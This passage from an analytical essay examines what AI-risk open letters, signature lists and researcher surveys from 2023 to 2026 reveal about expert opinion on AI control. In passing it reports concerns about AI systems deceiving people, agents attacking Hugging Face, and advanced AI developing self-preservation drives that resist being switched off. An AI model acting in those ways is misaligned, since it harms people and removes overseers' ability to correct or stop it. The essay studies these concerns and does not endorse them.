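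The events of September 2026 support him. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, OpenAI soon said it would do the same, and within three weeks six companies had accepted outside auditors. An organisation that only published reports could hardly have achieved that so quickly, though the Hugging Face attack had surely frightened everyone by then. Anthropic's caution has also sometimes set it back. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a good part of a lead of several months.

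The same mechanism can work in reverse, however. If competitors copy the safeguards Anthropic adopts, they also have less reason to keep one that it drops, and in February it dropped one of its most demanding. Amodei accepts that a company in the lead "also accelerates the field". He concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. thezvi stressed this concession because it suggests that Anthropic could get much of the benefit from second place, with less of the harm.

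Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, made a sharper objection in 2025. He accepted that Anthropic's employees were sincere, but argued that a safety-minded company that builds AI "makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). This claim is hard to test because nobody knows how governments would have treated OpenAI and Google if Anthropic had never existed.

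OpenAI's record supports the critics more clearly than Anthropic's. The company admitted in 2023 that it could not control a superintelligence, then closed the team it had set up to solve the problem and went on building more capable systems. Its pauses in 2026 show that it can stop, at least for a few weeks after something has gone wrong.

Both readings could be true, since the same people may sincerely fear the technology and also want to be first to build it. In practice, the readings differ on whether a company would stop when stopping was expensive and its competitors had not. Amodei wrote in November that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". thezvi could find no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how he would find out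 that he was wrong.

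## How the statements compare and what the lists of names show about expert opinion

Few of the texts that experts and AI executives have signed since 2023 plainly state that control is unsolved. The table lists all the texts by date, with two sets of company promises for comparison. The label "Implied" covers demands that would make little sense if the problem were solved, as well as forecasts that people may lose control.

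| Text | Control unsolved? | What the signers ask | Of whom | Binding on signers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stated | Six-month halt to training above GPT-4 | AI labs, then governments | No |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Omitted | Global priority for extinction risk | Nobody in particular | No |
| IDAIS Ditchley, October 2023 | Implied by a forecast | Registration, red lines, a third of research budgets for safety | Governments and developers | No |
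| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Implied, but hopeful | Five red lines, international audits | Governments and developers | No |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Omitted | Safety frameworks with risk thresholds | The signing companies | A promise, no penalty |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | Omitted | Freedom for staff to raise concerns | AI companies | No |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Stated | Emergency plans, safety cases, research on verification | States | No |
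| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | Implied by deception in existing systems | Safety evaluations, verifiable red lines | Developers and states | No |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Implied by a forecast | Agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Governments | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Implied | Prohibition, with conditions for lifting it | Nobody named | No |
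| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Implied | Prohibition, off switches, independent review | Developers and lawmakers | No |
| IDAIS London, April 2026 | Omitted, except as a future risk | Testing before release, defences against attacks | Governments and developers | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Implied by a forecast | Tools that could slow automated AI research | US government | No |
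| Mathematicians' letter, September 2026 | Omitted | Warnings to government and the media | Royal Society | No |
| Paper on an intelligence explosion, September 2026 | Stated for oversight by AI | Reporting, audits, plans to constrain an explosion | Governments | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Omitted | Internal controls, outside auditors | The signing companies | A promise, no penalty |
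| Call to isolate hacking-capable AI, October 2026 | Implied | No internet access by default | Developers | No |
| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | Attributed to Anthropic | Nothing; it is an accusation | – | No |

Only the Seoul commitments and the White House accord contain promises by the signers about their own conduct.

The people who stated outright that control is unsolved were discussing different things. The pause letter's signers meant the models that companies were racing to build in 2023. The claim in the 2026 paper was about one method, using AI to oversee AI. Only the 31 Venice signers meant AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence.

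### Broad lists and exact texts

Each claim that drafters add to a statement gives some people a reason not to sign. Suppose 80% of the people invited accept each claim, independently of the others. If people sign only what they fully accept, 80% would sign a text with one claim, 33% a text with five and 11% a text with ten. In practice, people who accept one claim are often likelier to accept the others, so the loss is usually smaller, but the 2023 extinction statement's drafters clearly feared losing signatures this way.

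A statement's demands, as well as its length, can discourage people from signing. The 2025 call for a prohibition is barely longer than the 2023 sentence, and more than 71,000 people signed it, but its demand kept the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic from signing. A long list can therefore lack the people whose agreement matters most.

Readers who want to know exactly what somebody believes usually learn more from the texts with fewer names, such as the September 2026 paper.

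People also tend to remember who signed a statement and how alarmed it sounded better than what it asked for. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a study of how to evaluate generative AI, groups the extinction statement with the March 2023 letter under the nickname "The Pause letters", though only the letter asked for a pause.

### What 500 signatures can mean

Imagine a field of 20,000 researchers, 500 of whom sign a statement. The table shows two ways this could happen.

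| | Most researchers agree | Few researchers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the field | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Agree with the statement | 16,000 (80%) | 2,000 (10%) |
| Agree and hear of it in time | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Agree, hear of it and sign | 500 | 500 |

The organisers could plausibly publish the same list whether most researchers agree with the statement or only a few do. If most agree, the statement may still reach only one in eight of those who do, and three-quarters of the people it reaches may be too busy to answer the email. If few agree, they may know each other well, forward the statement quickly and care enough to sign it.

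The number of signatures is *N* × *a* × *h* × *s*, where *N* is the size of the field, *a* is the share who agree with the statement, *h* is the share of that group who hear of it, and *s* is the share of those who then sign. The list gives only the product. Here *a* × *h* × *s* is 2.5%, so agreement could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Even the lower limit assumes that everyone who signed agreed, which Bruce Schneier has shown is not always true.

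More signatures would not settle the matter, because *h* or *s* can rise while *a* stays the same. That could explain some of the increase in laboratory signatures between the 2025 call and *Pacing the Frontier*.

For a real list, *N*, the number of people who could have signed, is also unknown. The Center for AI Safety accepted signatures from philosophers, doctors and a musician, so a large share of the world's educated people could have signed its statement. Counting only the AI researchers would help, but they would still have chosen for themselves whether to sign.

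The signatures cannot show a consensus, though some people read one into them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Its support includes the "hundreds of luminaries" who signed in 2023 and a survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. The other 62% put the chance lower. The claim could still be true, because a researcher who puts the chance at 5% may well think the threat significant.

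### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

That 38% comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI and surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *FAQ* on its method, in 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people, all the researchers it could find contact details for who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 2,778 replied, which it gives as a response rate of 15%. It paid respondents, sent many reminders, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that researchers' views on risk would have little effect on whether they replied.

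Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They had asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent got one of three versions of the question at random:

- The probability that future AI advances will cause this outcome. The median answer was 5%.
- The probability that they will cause it within the next 100 years. The median was again 5%.
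- The probability that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause it. The median was 10%.

The outcome is broader than the one in the 2023 sentence because it includes people surviving but permanently losing power. This makes the question more relevant to control, but it also means the respondents' 5% estimate is not for extinction alone.

The answers are also somewhat inconsistent, because losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI could ruin humanity, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the wording is the most likely explanation. A question that names a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. People also favour round numbers, so a small difference in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

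The researchers also described the alignment problem to some respondents and asked how hard it was compared with other problems in AI. More than half called it harder or much harder, and more than half thought it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. These are the survey's closest questions to whether control is unsolved, but they address it only indirectly. A problem can be harder than others and still be solved in time, and the researchers didn't ask whether anybody could control a superintelligent system today.

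### Who answers surveys

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not answer, so a survey also leaves many people's views unknown, but AI Impacts can at least look for signs that this skewed the results. Of the people who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people. If people already alarmed about the subject had produced the overall result, this group's median should have been lower.

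AI Impacts has an interest in defending its own survey, but these are sensible checks, and nobody can run them on a petition. Some bias remains. For example, women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the separate concern that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

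The wording of the questions may matter more than who answers them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that framing a question around extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. A larger 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues gives the objection some support, since only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk when asked to describe their main concern in their own words. AI Impacts points out that only 4% of those invited to that survey responded.

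The two results are compatible. A patient asked what bothers him may mention his back, then agree that he has a one in ten chance of a heart attack. The researchers who gave extinction a 5% or 10% chance may likewise worry mostly about something else. But politicians who read only the AI Impacts figures could easily get the wrong idea of what researchers usually talk about.

### The survey published in September 2026

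AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 answers.

The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%, higher than the median because a minority gave very large probabilities. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

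About 760 of the nearly 20,000 people invited, or under 4%, are known to have put the danger at 10% or more. To estimate the share for the whole field, we have to assume something about those who didn't answer. Suppose that researchers who put the danger at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer as the rest. If *p* is their true share of the field, then 2*p*/(1 + *p*) = 0.51, and *p* is about 34%. The estimate would then fall from half of researchers to a third, which is still a large minority. With a petition, worried people may be hundreds of times more likely to sign than unworried people, and no comparable correction is possible.

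The rise from 5% to 10% calls for similar caution. The summer's incidents cannot explain it, because the respondents answered in December 2024. Some of the respondents had probably become more worried, but the response rate had also fallen by a third, and the medians move in steps.

The survey is most useful for separating opinions that a list of names combines. When asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of respondents chose faster than now, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. Support for "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. But 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety, which is the best evidence for something like a consensus. The respondents were far from agreeing to slow down, let alone to the prohibition that the 2025 signers wanted until there is a scientific consensus on safety.

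The respondents were also more worried about false information than about loss of control. Asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% saw substantial or extreme reason for concern in AI that makes false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. That 46% is still far above the 3% who named existential risk unprompted in O'Donovan's survey.

The organisers think their survey underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences it draws on. These researchers know the newest systems best. The answers were also given more than a year and a half before the agents' attack on Hugging Face.

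Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer poll, which the online publication Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October 2026. Almost 40% of the 103 researchers polled wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample is too small to show that opinion has changed since 2024.

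### Why experts disagree about existential risk

AI Impacts asked researchers how worried they were, but learned less about why. Field (2025) tried to find out in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, where "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a short text.

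Field found that respondents' beliefs fell into two worldviews, which he calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could turn off an AI that behaved badly. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and were more worried. This division is a little too neat, because Field drew it from correlations, some of them fairly weak, and many respondents may hold a mixture of both views.

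One of his statements is closer to the question of control than anything AI Impacts asked: "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Only 35% agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93, which is close to undecided, and AI safety researchers averaged 1.29. But a respondent could disagree because of the word "always" and still think that people could turn off nearly all AI systems.

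Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that such risks were generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both. Someone in this group could sign the 2023 extinction statement because they think the danger deserves attention, or refuse because they think other people exaggerate it, and either decision would show only part of their opinion.

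Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who knew less about it. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

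The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through the same fellowship programme that supported Field's study, so they were likely to be both knowledgeable and worried. His own experiment also counts slightly against his explanation. He assigned respondents at random to read one of four texts, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment and a magazine article that avoided existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. But five minutes of reading adds very little familiarity, and only 87 people got that far.

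### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter what their signatures meant, which surveys of the field cannot explain. They did the research for *Why They're Worried* within weeks of the letter, as students on an MIT course. They wrote to 143 signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, among them academics and company executives from five continents. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but the interviewees read and approved the passages about them.

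Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who works on robotics and machine learning in Johannesburg, said that signers weigh up a document like this, and that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

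Some people signed because they wanted regulators to act, and others because they wanted the public to understand AI better. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, which is close to the Future of Life Institute's argument.

Most did not fear an apocalypse either. They talked about convincing phishing emails, fake kidnapping calls made with cloned voices, people who grow too attached to chatbots, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. A few, such as the programmer James Koppel, worried most about existential risk.

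But many of them worried about control. Camilo Rojas of the MIT Media Lab said that people often have "no idea" what the latest models are doing, and the two students heard the same from many others. Alessandro Saffiotti, a roboticist at Örebro University in Sweden, said that people were building systems too complex to "understand and control". Andrew Barto worried about alignment. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called it all "just bad engineering".

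In these interviews, the signatories largely agreed with the letter's claim that developers did not understand their own systems, but they had little faith in the pause it demanded. The signatures were therefore better evidence for the claim about control than for the policy.

This may not hold for every list, since it is hard to sign a one-sentence statement while disagreeing with most of it. Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec wrote to replied, and signatories with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves. Their sample is too small to show how common it is to sign with such reservations, but it does show that serious scientists do it. The 71,390 signatures on the 2025 call may not all represent support for a worldwide ban, because some of those people may also have signed to draw attention to the issue without expecting a ban.

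### What a name adds

A survey gives a doctoral student with one paper the same weight as Geoffrey Hinton, and an anonymous respondent who ticks 10% without much thought never has to defend the figure. Readers of a signed list can weigh the names themselves, look up what each person has said elsewhere, and ask them about it later. Because Schneier's endorsement was public, he could publicly withdraw it.

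A signature is also stronger evidence of what the signer believes when signing carries a risk. A professor risks very little by asking companies to stop training large models, but the fifteen laboratory employees on the 2025 list signed against their employers' interests, so they deserve more attention than their number suggests. The risk to a chief executive is harder to judge, because critics suspect that talk of danger is good publicity.

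Lists of staff also help to fill the gap that AI Impacts found in its own sample. *Pacing the Frontier* has 533 names from Anthropic, and anyone with the company's headcount could work out what share of its staff had signed. The same can't be done for the world's AI experts, because their total number is unknown. A decision not to sign would also be slightly more informative at Anthropic, because the staff had presumably all heard of the letter and their employer had endorsed it.

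The most informative testimony of 2026 came from individuals, not lists. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning, Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research there, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that researchers did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*. He also said that the risk from today's models was low. His statements are more precise than any text his chief executive has signed, and he is better placed than almost anyone to know whether such a plan exists. They are still one man's opinion, and he was not speaking for the company.

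Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has since published filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that the twelve are not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and too many of them work on safety. When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her salary.
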